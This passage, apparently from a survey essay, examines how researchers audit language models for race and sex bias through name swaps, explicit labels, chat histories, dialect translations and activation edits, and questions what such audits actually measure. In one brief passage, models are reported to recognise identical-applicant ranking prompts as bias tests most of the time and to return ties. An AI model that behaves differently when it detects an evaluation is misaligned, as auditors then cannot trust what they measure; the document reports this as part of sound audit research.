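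GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. Kline and colleagues had found a gap of 1.6 points among large American employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Seven favoured Black-sounding names by between 0.61 and 3.01 points, and two more did so by margins that are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

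Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model. Gaebler and colleagues found that a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority candidates, so two careful name-swapping audits give opposite answers on whether GPT-3.5 favours white applicants. The difference in version may explain the disagreement, as may the difference in task. Gaebler and colleagues asked for ratings of real teachers with long interview transcripts, while Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on a short profile, for which GPT-3.5-turbo returned yes 91 per cent of the time.

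### From names to race

Gao and colleagues write that a positive gap "indicates pro-White discrimination". Their experiment shows that changing the names, in these profiles and with this prompt, changed how often the model answered yes. A larger sample would make that result more precise but would not make it a result about race.

To isolate race, an auditor first has to state which names count as cues for which race, and show that the names indicate those races among the people whose applications the model will receive. The model also has to infer the intended race from the names. If the names suggest class as well, the auditor must either argue that perceived class is part of perceived race or test whether the gap in the model's responses remains when the application includes a line about the applicant's background. Finally, the two groups must deserve the same answer, which is easy to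 show here because the qualifications are identical.

These premises would support the claim that the model treats some applicants worse because of race. To report 2.12 points as *the* effect of race, the auditor would also have to show that the other cues in the mapping shift the answers by about the same amount, but neither audit varied those cues.

In Gaebler and colleagues' audit, titles and pronouns state the applicant's sex outright, while only the name indicates race. In Gao and colleagues' profiles, the name alone indicates both sex and race.

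### How often the answer changes anyway

In Gao and colleagues' counts, GPT-oss-120b gave the two profiles different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12 per cent of the total. The white-sounding name got the yes in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black-sounding name in 1,421, so the gap was only 0.16 points. GPT-3.5-turbo had a much larger gap but gave different answers in less than 6 per cent of pairs. Either particular names often change GPT-oss-120b's decisions, in both directions, or its answers are unstable. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, and treated the answers as deterministic, but in practice this setting does not always produce the same answer twice. Submitting the same profiles again would have shown how much of the 12 per cent was noise.

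Several medical audits now include such a rerun. *Instability Floors* (2026) measures how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. It uses this rate as a baseline for the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the patient's described group changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) adopts this baseline and reports it alongside its bias estimates. If a model's flip rate is below its baseline, an auditor cannot attribute the flips to race or sex.

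Nor can the auditor conclude that race and sex made no difference. Suppose the model says yes with probability p under one name and q under another. The chance that two independent runs, one under each name, disagree is

F = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs under the same name disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two baselines gives

F − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

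If the model says yes 50 per cent of the time under one name (p) and 40 per cent under the other (q), the answers differ in 50 per cent of pairs, compared with 49 per cent when each name is paired with itself. A gap of ten percentage points, three times what Bertrand and Mullainathan found, therefore raises the flip rate by only one point. Flip rates are useful for finding unstable models but poor at detecting bias. Comparing the two rates of yes directly gives p − q, in which random flips cancel out.

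Some models are too unstable to audit. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) drops one model whose repeated predictions agreed exactly in only 3.72 per cent of cases. For written answers, *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares summaries of the same résumé under different names to summaries generated under one name with different random draws. The wording overlapped slightly less when the name changed, so the names had an effect beyond the noise. Gaebler and colleagues found in trial runs that ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point, but they expected that averaging over thousands of files would let them detect differences of a tenth of a point.

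### Rating, ranking and being listed first

Name-swapping experiments on different models and tasks have found bias in different directions, and one proposed explanation was how the question is asked. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this explanation in hiring, lending and medical triage with five current models and 40,726 requests. They put 40 names on the same twelve profiles in each field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants.

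They found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups survived correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the earlier benchmark and too little to count as a finding by their own standard. Being first in a list of four improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised units, this effect was 0.094 and the largest difference between groups was 0.049, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which is larger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found in *Can AI Judge You?* that the order of two résumés affected which one a model chose. Names signalling race or Indian caste had little or no effect in the four models they tested.

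The models always ranked the four applications equal when the only difference between them was the name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of bias 89 per cent of the time. A tie therefore does not show how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran had to estimate the effects on ranking from sets of applicants of varying quality, which the models rarely described as tests.

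One of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks shows how easily an audit can fail to hold everything else fixed. The schedule that paired names with profiles had put Black-sounding names on weaker applications, which made a reworded prompt appear to bias the models against those names. Under the original wording, those applications scored an average of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white-sounding names. The effect disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications.

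A null result on names is weak evidence about other cues. A model may ignore a name and still respond to a dialect, a college or an explicit label. Auditors have also used names more than any other cue, so developers have had the most reason to train against them. And if a file already conveys race through the applicant's speech or work history, a new name adds little to what the model can infer, so swapping it may change nothing even when the model treats the groups differently. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their results may not carry over to dialect, explicit statements or photographs, and they did not measure how clearly each model read the names. GPT-5.2's results varied 5 to 18 times more between kinds of cue than from run to run, according to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026).

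### The name of the person asking

A chatbot may also treat users differently because of their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study for ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, reports that the chatbot had access to a name in about 15 per cent of a user's chats. The researchers took the first messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.

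A second language model judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would express a harmful stereotype. One request was for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT could take to mean education or engineering. If it chose each meaning half the time, whatever the name, the woman would get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse would happen in another quarter. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case. If women got the education answer 70 per cent of the time and men 40 per cent, the score would be 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30, the difference between 70 and 40 per cent.

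On a random sample of English messages, the gender bias score was below 0.1 per cent for every model tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2 per cent when GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories. Across four models and tasks, reinforcement learning late in training reduced the bias by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. Human ratings closely matched the judging model's ratings for gender, but matched them less closely for race.

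The audit compares a Melissa and an Anthony who type the same message. Real Melissas and Anthonys may ask about different things and write in different ways, and Eloundou and colleagues note that their method misses bias tied to topic or style. They also filtered out the few messages that implied a gender or race. If ChatGPT gave worse answers on subjects that women ask about more often, this test would not detect it. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI accepts that information other than names probably also affects fairness to users. The company still includes a first-person fairness evaluation in its system card for GPT-5.6.

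### Asking a model to disregard race and sex

Users can also tell a model to ignore the attribute. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using two older models, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions that stated the person's race and sex, plus a blind version that mentioned neither and used "they".

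Stating race and sex moved GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 logits (the logarithm of the odds of a yes) in one direction or the other, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. This shift compares a labelled person with an unlabelled one, so it includes the effect of adding any label, which also makes the prompt look more like a question about discrimination. Most of the shift was not a preference for one group over another.

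Instructions to ignore race and sex, or not to discriminate, partly reduced the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind answers. The worst instruction was to answer as if the model did not know the person's race and sex, which increased GPT-4.1's average distance from its blind answer to 9.24 logits. Showing the model a redacted version of the case and telling it to consider only that version left the distance at 7.25 logits.

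Running the redacted case in a fresh conversation worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a new copy of itself. When a model received the copy's answer to a properly redacted case, it usually adopted that answer, and the significant group differences disappeared. However, the models rarely used the tool unprompted. Even when asked what it would decide without knowing race and sex, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 35 per cent of cases, and in 18 per cent of those calls it left in pronouns that revealed the person's sex.

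Deciding what to redact still requires a mapping from cues to attributes. In these invented cases, race and sex appear only as labels and pronouns, so deleting those removes all information about them. The teaching applications are real documents, and their remaining text still predicts race and sex. Redacting everything predictive would remove much of the work history and most of the interview.

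### Training a model to give matching answers

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to respond alike to both versions of a prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a project at Meta, write the two versions as

x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′)

Here a and a′ are two values of the attribute, such as "female" and "male", C is all the non-demographic content of the prompt, and T is a template that combines C with one of the two values. The model is counterfactually invariant if the substance and tone of its replies have about the same distribution for x and x′.

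This is sometimes the wrong goal, since a request for notable female filmmakers needs a different answer from one for male filmmakers. Demir and colleagues therefore sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether the attribute should matter. They labelled 1,737 pairs invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic, meaning that either kind of answer is acceptable. Cooking instructions are invariant, and advice before a blind date is agnostic. They admit that these labels involve contestable moral judgements. Few audits record in writing, for each pair, whether the attribute should matter.

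Reinforcement learning usually relies on a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The one Demir and colleagues used was itself biased. It gave an identical reply a higher score when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black one in 69 per cent of comparisons, and a man instead of a woman in 74 per cent. Scores for different prompts also have no common scale. Their best method therefore scores both sets of replies under the same prompt. If y is a reply to the female prompt x, y′ a reply to the male prompt x′, r the reward and s a rule that swaps words such as "he" and "she", the gap is

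E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, s(y′))]

Training penalises the squares of this gap and the corresponding gap under x′. In tests on a small model, ordinary reinforcement learning made the replies more helpful but increased the differences between groups. The new method slowed that increase but did not prevent it.

Demir and colleagues present their condition as a version of Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, but it is closer to the résumé experiment because it holds C fixed.

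The notation also works only if every prompt divides cleanly into an attribute, a, and everything else, C. Demir and colleagues' prompts do, because their swap rule changes only explicit labels such as "Black" or "female", and the grammar to match, not names or implicit cues. A transcript of a teacher's interview does not divide this way. If dialect is part of race, changing a changes the wording of nearly every answer, and C can include at most what the answers have in common across dialects. Deciding what they have in common, and whether a college or a job belongs to C or to a, requires a stated mapping from cues to attributes, which the formula presupposes.

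## Experiments that signal the same group in several ways

A mapping is causally consistent only if changing race through a name, a dialect or an explicit label changes a model's answers by about the same amount. In 2026, researchers tested this on a large scale by asking models the same questions while signalling the user's group in several ways.

### Four ways to tell a model who is asking

The largest of these tests is *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and to two small models with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts came from 14,440 questions in which a user asks whether to seek medical care, what starting salary to request, or whether some treatment is illegal. The model had to reply with yes, no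 or a dollar amount, and the user's race and sex should have made no difference to any answer.

Each question had a plain version and many versions with a cue. The name versions included a line that looked like the chatbot's stored memory of the user and gave a first name, such as Tyrone, taken from three published lists. The explicit-label versions included the same kind of line, but it stated that the user was, for instance, a Black male. The chat-history versions included an earlier conversation by a real Black or white American before the question. The dialect versions were translated by GPT-5 nano into African American English (also called African American Vernacular English). For example, a user with unexplained weight loss wrote "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days."

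They then measured how far each cue c moved the answer to each question i from the answer to the plain version:

d_c(i) = Ȳ_c(i) − Ȳ_0(i)

Ȳ_c(i) is the average answer with the cue (the share of yes answers or the mean salary), and Ȳ_0(i) is the average without it. Finally, they correlated these shifts across questions. Two cues have a correlation of 1 if they raise and lower the answers to the same questions in the same proportions.

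| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, chat histories from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, chat histories and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

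By this measure, the way the researchers signalled a group mattered more than which group it was.

Some of the agreement would appear even in a model that ignored the cues. Every shift subtracts the same plain-version average, so a chance error in that average pushes all the shifts for a question in the same direction. The plain average for each question comes from one answer by GPT-5.2 and three by each of the other models, while the average for the Black names on one list comes from 100 times as many. If a model ignored the cues and each answer were an independent draw, the expected correlation between cues A and B would be

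r = (1/n₀) / √[(1/n₀ + 1/n_A) × (1/n₀ + 1/n_B)]

where n₀, n_A and n_B are the numbers of answers behind the three averages. For two lists of names this gives 0.99, the same as the reported figure. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that different name lists move a model alike, or that a model treats Black and white users alike. The low correlations are more informative. There were as many chat histories as names, so a model that ignored both would show a correlation of 0.99 between them, well above the 0.70 that histories show with other cues. For dialect and names the formula gives 0.70, because each question has only one translation, but dialect's average with the other cues is 0.49.

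A cue can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the group. One of the chat histories is about whether Coke is better than Pepsi, and putting it before a medical question might affect the answer whoever the user is. Causal consistency requires only that a change from white to Black have the same effect through histories as through names, even if histories and names differ in their overall effect.

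### Gaps that change direction

Tonneau and colleagues tested this more directly. For each cue, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue gave a ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues for sex showed the same pattern, also in eight of the nine combinations.

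Most of the gaps were small. The race ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.08. Those for names and chat histories were usually close to 1, while those for dialect and labels differed from 1 more often. For GPT-5.2's healthcare answers, the ratio ranged from 0.993 to 1.077 depending on the cue. An auditor who wanted one figure for race could do no better than the midpoint, 1.035, which is off by 0.042 at either end. That error is larger than the effect the midpoint implies, a difference of 0.035 from 1.

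The researchers also found that an auditor who used a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent of the time for sex. They describe these disagreements as errors about the direction of the gap, but the count includes cases in which only the single cue or only the majority showed a gap, so reversals are rarer than these figures.

Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations, more often than any other kind of cue. However, the dialect ratio compares African American English with the plain question, which has no white cue, whereas a name audit compares a Black name with a white one. The ratio therefore counts any effect of unusual wording as an effect of race. Tonneau and colleagues reply that Llama and OLMo predicted a white writer for almost every plain question. GPT-5.2 usually output "unknown", so this defence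 is weaker for that model.

### How clearly a cue signals the group

One of their two explanations is that some cues signal a group more clearly than others. They asked each model whether the writer of a prompt was Black, white or unknown. When the cue was a label, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99 per cent of the time, and OLMo did so 65 per cent of the time. When the cue was African American English, Llama answered "Black" 14.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7 per cent. Black names led to that answer in 5 to 11 per cent of cases for Llama and 9 to 36 per cent for GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names. Chat histories led to it in under 2 per cent of cases.

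The figures for names are far below the 90 per cent or more that Gaebler and colleagues found for most models. They used full names they had selected as the strongest signals. Tonneau and colleagues used only first names, including Byron and Jackson, which many readers would not assume belonged to a Black man.

A weak signal can hide unequal treatment, as with the Black names that fewer of Gaddis's respondents recognised as Black. But a cue can also change answers without any sign that the model has inferred the user's race. OLMo never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet it suggested salaries about 8 per cent lower to those writers. A model may use an inference about race when giving advice that it does not report when asked, but this result is also compatible with a model that responds only to the wording.

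### What else comes with the cue

The other explanation is that each cue brings its own linguistic features. Tonneau and colleagues measured these with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from sentence and word length. The plain questions averaged grade 6.1. Translation into African American English lowered the grade by 0.7, names and labels raised it by 1.1 to 1.6, and chat histories raised it by about 5.

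They then ran regressions that predicted each answer from the race the model inferred, the race the cue was meant to signal, and the reading grade, comparing only versions of the same question. Reading grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, and inferred race did so in seven. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white, and $254 lower for each extra reading grade. At that rate, the five extra grades that come with a chat history would offset the entire $1,239 difference.

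The researchers did not assign reading grades or inferences at random, so these coefficients do not measure the effect of changing either one. Reading grade may be a proxy for anything else that a long conversation adds. When the researchers also adjusted for length, variety of vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, the coefficient for inferred race fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4 in Llama's legal answers and rose from $339 to $1,310 in OLMo's salary answers. The regressions show that the cues differ in more than race, but not how much of each gap race explains.

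### High correlations and different disparities

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave 1,666 questions to seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families and collected more than 10.5 million answers. They varied the user's race, gender or age and signalled it with six cues: a name or a label, each placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), and chat histories from either real people or a language model. The answers under any two cues had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.96, which seems at first to contradict the finding that cues agree only in part.

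This figure is high partly because the researchers correlated the answers, not the shifts from a plain version. Suppose a model recommends salaries of $60,000, $90,000 and $150,000 for three jobs. A label changes these to $61,000, $90,000 and $149,000, and a chat history changes them to $59,000, $90,000 and $151,000. The two changed sets of salaries have a correlation of almost 1, because both mostly reflect the jobs. But the shifts are +$1,000, $0 and −$1,000 for the label and −$1,000, $0 and +$1,000 for the history, so their correlation is −1. Answers can therefore correlate highly even when the cues move them in opposite directions.

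Weeber and colleagues did find that disparities between groups differed by cue. Across 24 task-attribute combinations, names in the system prompt produced significant differences between groups in one case, labels in the user's message in 20, and histories written by real people in nine. Another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of those nine cases. On two tasks, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues, histories and labels tended to shift the results for Black and white users in opposite directions.

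They suggest that a model treats a label in the user's message as a request to use that information, but may not associate a name or a conversation with a group. Position may also matter, since the user's message comes after the system prompt.

Their results for chat histories are hard to attribute to group membership because they used five conversations per group and did not match the topics. With thousands of answers per conversation, a statistical test can easily detect a difference between two groups of five conversations, even if it comes from what those people happened to discuss. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 sets of conversations from each of two sources, and in one source the conversations within a set began with the same request.

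### A null result in pain care

Labels and names made little difference in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). Young and Matthews gave medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off. Each case had eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Either a label or a name signalled the patient's race and sex. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

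None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Because a difference can fail to reach significance for lack of data, Young and Matthews also tested whether they could rule out gaps above a chosen size. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings. For opioid offers, they could rule out a gap of more than five percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons.

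Six differences remained statistically significant after a less strict correction, which adjusted only for the comparisons within one configuration. All six came from labels and favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men in the same cases.

Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The gap was 0.13 points when the white man was called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. An audit with one name per group could have reported an effect of the name Greg Baker as an effect of race. Young and Matthews present the difference between the two names as a hypothesis, which they did not formally test.

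If neither labels nor names affect the answers, they are interchangeable only in a trivial sense, because any mapping from names to races would fit the results, even a random one. The pain study is good evidence about how these models rate pain in short cases, but it cannot show whether labels and names would have the same effect on a task where race does affect the answers.

### Why the three studies differ

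| | Tonneau and colleagues | Weeber and colleagues | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with the attribute | The user | The user | A patient in a case |
| Names | Gaps mostly near zero | Significant differences in 1 of 24 cases (system prompt) | No difference survives correction |
| Labels | Larger gaps, in both directions | Significant differences in 20 of 24 cases (user's message) | A few small differences, favouring Black patients |
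| Chat histories | Gaps mostly near zero | Significant differences in 9 of 24 cases | Not tested |
| Dialect | The least agreement with other cues | Not tested | Not tested |

Names had little effect in any of the three studies. Labels had more effect than names in all three, but the size of the difference varied. A user who mentions their race before asking for advice may appear to want the model to consider it. A doctor's note that describes a patient as a Black woman does not give that impression, which may be why labels mattered less in the pain study.

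The tasks also differed in how easily a cue could change the model's answer. A cue could more easily change the answer to a borderline question about whether to see a doctor than the answers to the clinicians' cases that Young and Matthews used. In 9 of the 17 configurations they tested on those cases, the model offered white men an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, so it could hardly offer anyone else one more often. In their pilot, which included the patient's own pain rating, the models repeated that rating in 61 to 100 per cent of their answers.

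The studies also used different standards for what counts as a difference. With millions of answers, Tonneau and colleagues could treat gaps of around 1 per cent as real. Young and Matthews treated each medical case as a single observation and corrected for more than a thousand tests, so they could have missed a gap of that size in opioid decisions. They also left out dialect and chat histories, the two cues whose results differed most often from those of the other cues.

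### Matched guises

Dialect is the hardest cue to vary alone because it changes the wording of the whole message. Linguists have studied reactions to dialect since 1960 with the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all of which are now old.

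They began with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. They inserted a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. The basic measure for an adjective x is

log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)]

averaged over the pairs of tweets. If "lazy" has a probability of 2 per cent after the dialect version and 1 per cent after the other, the score for that pair is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective with the dialect.

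GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about Black people explicitly, the top five adjectives were all positive and included "intelligent" and "brilliant". In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. Training on human feedback made the explicit associations more positive but did not clearly change the associations with dialect.

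The label and the dialect thus produced opposite results for the same group. An auditor who used only labels would have concluded that GPT-4 was favorable toward Black people.

### Prejudice against a dialect or against non-standard English

A model might respond in this way to any departure from standard English. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) describe several controls for this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of the same study. They measured how much more strongly a text evoked certain stereotypes than its standard English version did. These were the stereotypes of African Americans that American students had reported in 1933.

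| Text | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| Stories in African American English | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Tweets in African American English | 0.097 |
| Standard English tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| "Finna" (about to), a feature of African American English | 0.070 |
| "Fixin to", a Southern variant with the same meaning | 0.033 |
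| "He am going", a feature the researchers invented | −0.005 (not significant) |

The tweets with random errors were also harder for the models to predict than the tweets in dialect, so difficulty alone does not explain the stereotypes. Sentences of 10 to 15 words with at least three features of African American English evoked these stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with only one.

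These controls show that a general bias against dialects or errors cannot fully explain the effect. It could still explain part of it, because random errors produced half the effect of African American English, as did Appalachian English in the stories. Hofmann and colleagues reply that random errors sometimes reproduce features of African American English, such as a missing "is". But the overlap could also mean that models penalise some features of the dialect because they look like mistakes. The researchers ran these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three older model families, so the results do not show what causes the effect in GPT-4 or its successors.

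The controls also do not separate race from social class or schooling. Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people heard a Black speaker give an alibi. Listeners judged the speaker to be more working-class, less educated and more criminal when the alibi was in African American English than when the same alibi was in standard English. The speaker was Black in both versions, so the dialect could change these judgments even if listeners' beliefs about the speaker's race stayed much the same. A language model given the two versions of a tweet may likewise be responding to apparent schooling.

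An auditor therefore has to decide what a change of dialect represents. Many Black Americans write in standard English, and some people who use African American English are not Black. A mapping that counts standard English as white would put most professional writing by Black people in the wrong group. The auditor would be more accurate to treat the comparison as one between Black people who write differently, or between dialects. On a thick account of race, discrimination against the dialect can still be racial discrimination, but the auditor has to argue for that separately.

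### Dialect and newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-generation model rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models rated the standard English tweets as more articulate. The average gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 times the standard deviation of the gaps between paired tweets, a moderate effect. The models barely distinguished the tweets on determination.

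When the two tweets appeared side by side, most gaps grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the share of traits with a gap above 0.5 standard deviations rose from 67 to 91 per cent. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such change when they compared separate ratings of job applicants with rankings. The results may differ because their applications varied only in a name, while two versions of a tweet give the model an obvious difference in language to rate.

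In side-by-side comparisons, stating the dialect of each tweet widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that models are more positive when the group is explicit. But the two studies used different labels. Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people without showing any dialect, whereas the newer study named the dialect of a tweet that the model could also read. The newer study also asked models to rate the tweet, not its author. A low sophistication rating might reflect the informal writing, so these results are weaker evidence about how a model would treat a person.

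A dialect combines many cues, and they differ in their effects. In the older models, the use of "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be drinking", evoked stereotypes more than eight times as strongly as leaving the "s" off "she sings". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tend to continue a text in standard English even when it begins in African American English. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this most strongly. Evoking stereotypes and switching to standard English are different outcomes, so features may rank differently on each, but an auditor cannot assume that one sentence in dialect is equivalent to another.

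This matters most when a model writes the dialect. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Llama 3 model used habitual "be" only 14 per cent as often as people do, and underused several other features. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano for their translations. One native speaker checked all 546 phrases used to build their questions and corrected two. Serious mistakes are therefore unlikely, but a reviewer may accept a phrase that few people would write. Some translations also changed more than grammar, for instance by spelling "bruising" as "bruizin'" or calling Chicago "Chi-Town". Those choices make the writer sound more casual as well as more likely to be Black.

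### The effect of one feature of a text

Statisticians have methods for separating a feature of a text from others that usually accompany it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish the natural effect of a feature, which includes whatever tends to come with it, from its isolated effect. They divide a text into the feature of interest, a, which is either present (1) or absent (0), and the rest of the text, R. If Y(a, R) is a reader's response, the isolated effect is

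τ* = E[Y(1, R) − Y(0, R)]

where R has the same distribution, chosen by the researcher, in both terms.

Suppose an auditor collects messages in African American English, of which 80 per cent are informal, and messages in standard English, of which 20 per cent are informal. A model approves the requests in them at these invented rates:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 40% | 50% |
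| Standard English | 45% | 55% |

On average, the model approves 42 per cent of the requests in African American English (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50) and 53 per cent of those in standard English. The natural effect of the dialect is therefore −11 percentage points. Within each column, the difference is −5 points, which is the isolated effect. The other 6 points arise because the messages in dialect are more often informal.

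Real texts differ in too many ways to sort into two categories, so Lin and colleagues train a classifier to estimate how likely the feature is, given the rest of the text. They give more weight to texts in which the feature's presence or absence is unusual. In the example, a formal message in African American English would count four times as much as an informal one. They combine these weights with a second model's predictions of the response, and the estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are.

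The method still needs a description of the rest of the text, and any description leaves something out. Lin and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most

σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ reflects how badly the second model predicts responses, and ν reflects how extreme the weights are. C_Y and C_D are the researcher's assumptions about how much the omitted features matter. A more detailed description usually reduces σ, but it also makes the feature easier to predict from the rest of the text, which makes the weights more extreme and increases ν.

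One test used Amazon reviews with artificial outcomes, so the true effects were known. The estimates got closer to those effects as the rest of the review was described in more detail. A test on real data was less conclusive. It used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Every confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero.

Tonneau and colleagues' regressions resemble a simple version of this method in which a single number, the reading grade, describes the rest of the text. Some coefficients changed greatly after they added more features, as one would expect when a description omits something important.

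Dialect is a difficult case because its features appear throughout the message. A description detailed enough to record spelling and verb forms would reveal the dialect almost perfectly. The method also needs positivity, the condition that Tolbert doubted for some racial comparisons. If the auditor's collection contains no formal messages in African American English, the auditor cannot learn from it how a model would respond to one.

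An auditor of a language model can fill such gaps by asking speakers of the dialect to write the missing messages, in formal and informal versions, and then sending them to the model. But the auditor still has to decide which features of the text belong to the dialect and which don't. The estimate should include the effect of "bruizin'" if it counts as part of the dialect, but the auditor should hold it fixed if it counts as casual spelling. The same messages and answers will therefore give different estimates depending on how the auditor classifies it.

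## Experiments that change the attribute inside the model

A researcher with access to a language model's internals can keep the text the same and change the numbers the model computes from it. Each layer of the model turns every token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. If part of an activation records whether an applicant is probably Black or white, the researcher can set that part directly, which is impossible with a human employer. This would change the model's internal estimate of race, which changing the applicant's name affects only indirectly and along with much else.

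### Finding a direction and moving along it

The simplest way to look for such a part is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on many prompts about Black applicants and many about white applicants, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (0, 0) for Black names and (4, 3) for white names. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the direction with length 1 is u = (0.8, 0.6). An activation v has the position v·u along this direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The two averages have positions 0 and 5, and an applicant with the activation (5, 5) has position 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. To give that applicant a new position p, the researcher computes

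v′ = v − (v·u − p)u

| Edit | New position | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Move to the midpoint between the groups | 2.5 | (1.4, 2.3) |
| Swap in the position of another applicant, here 1 | 1 | (0.2, 1.4) |

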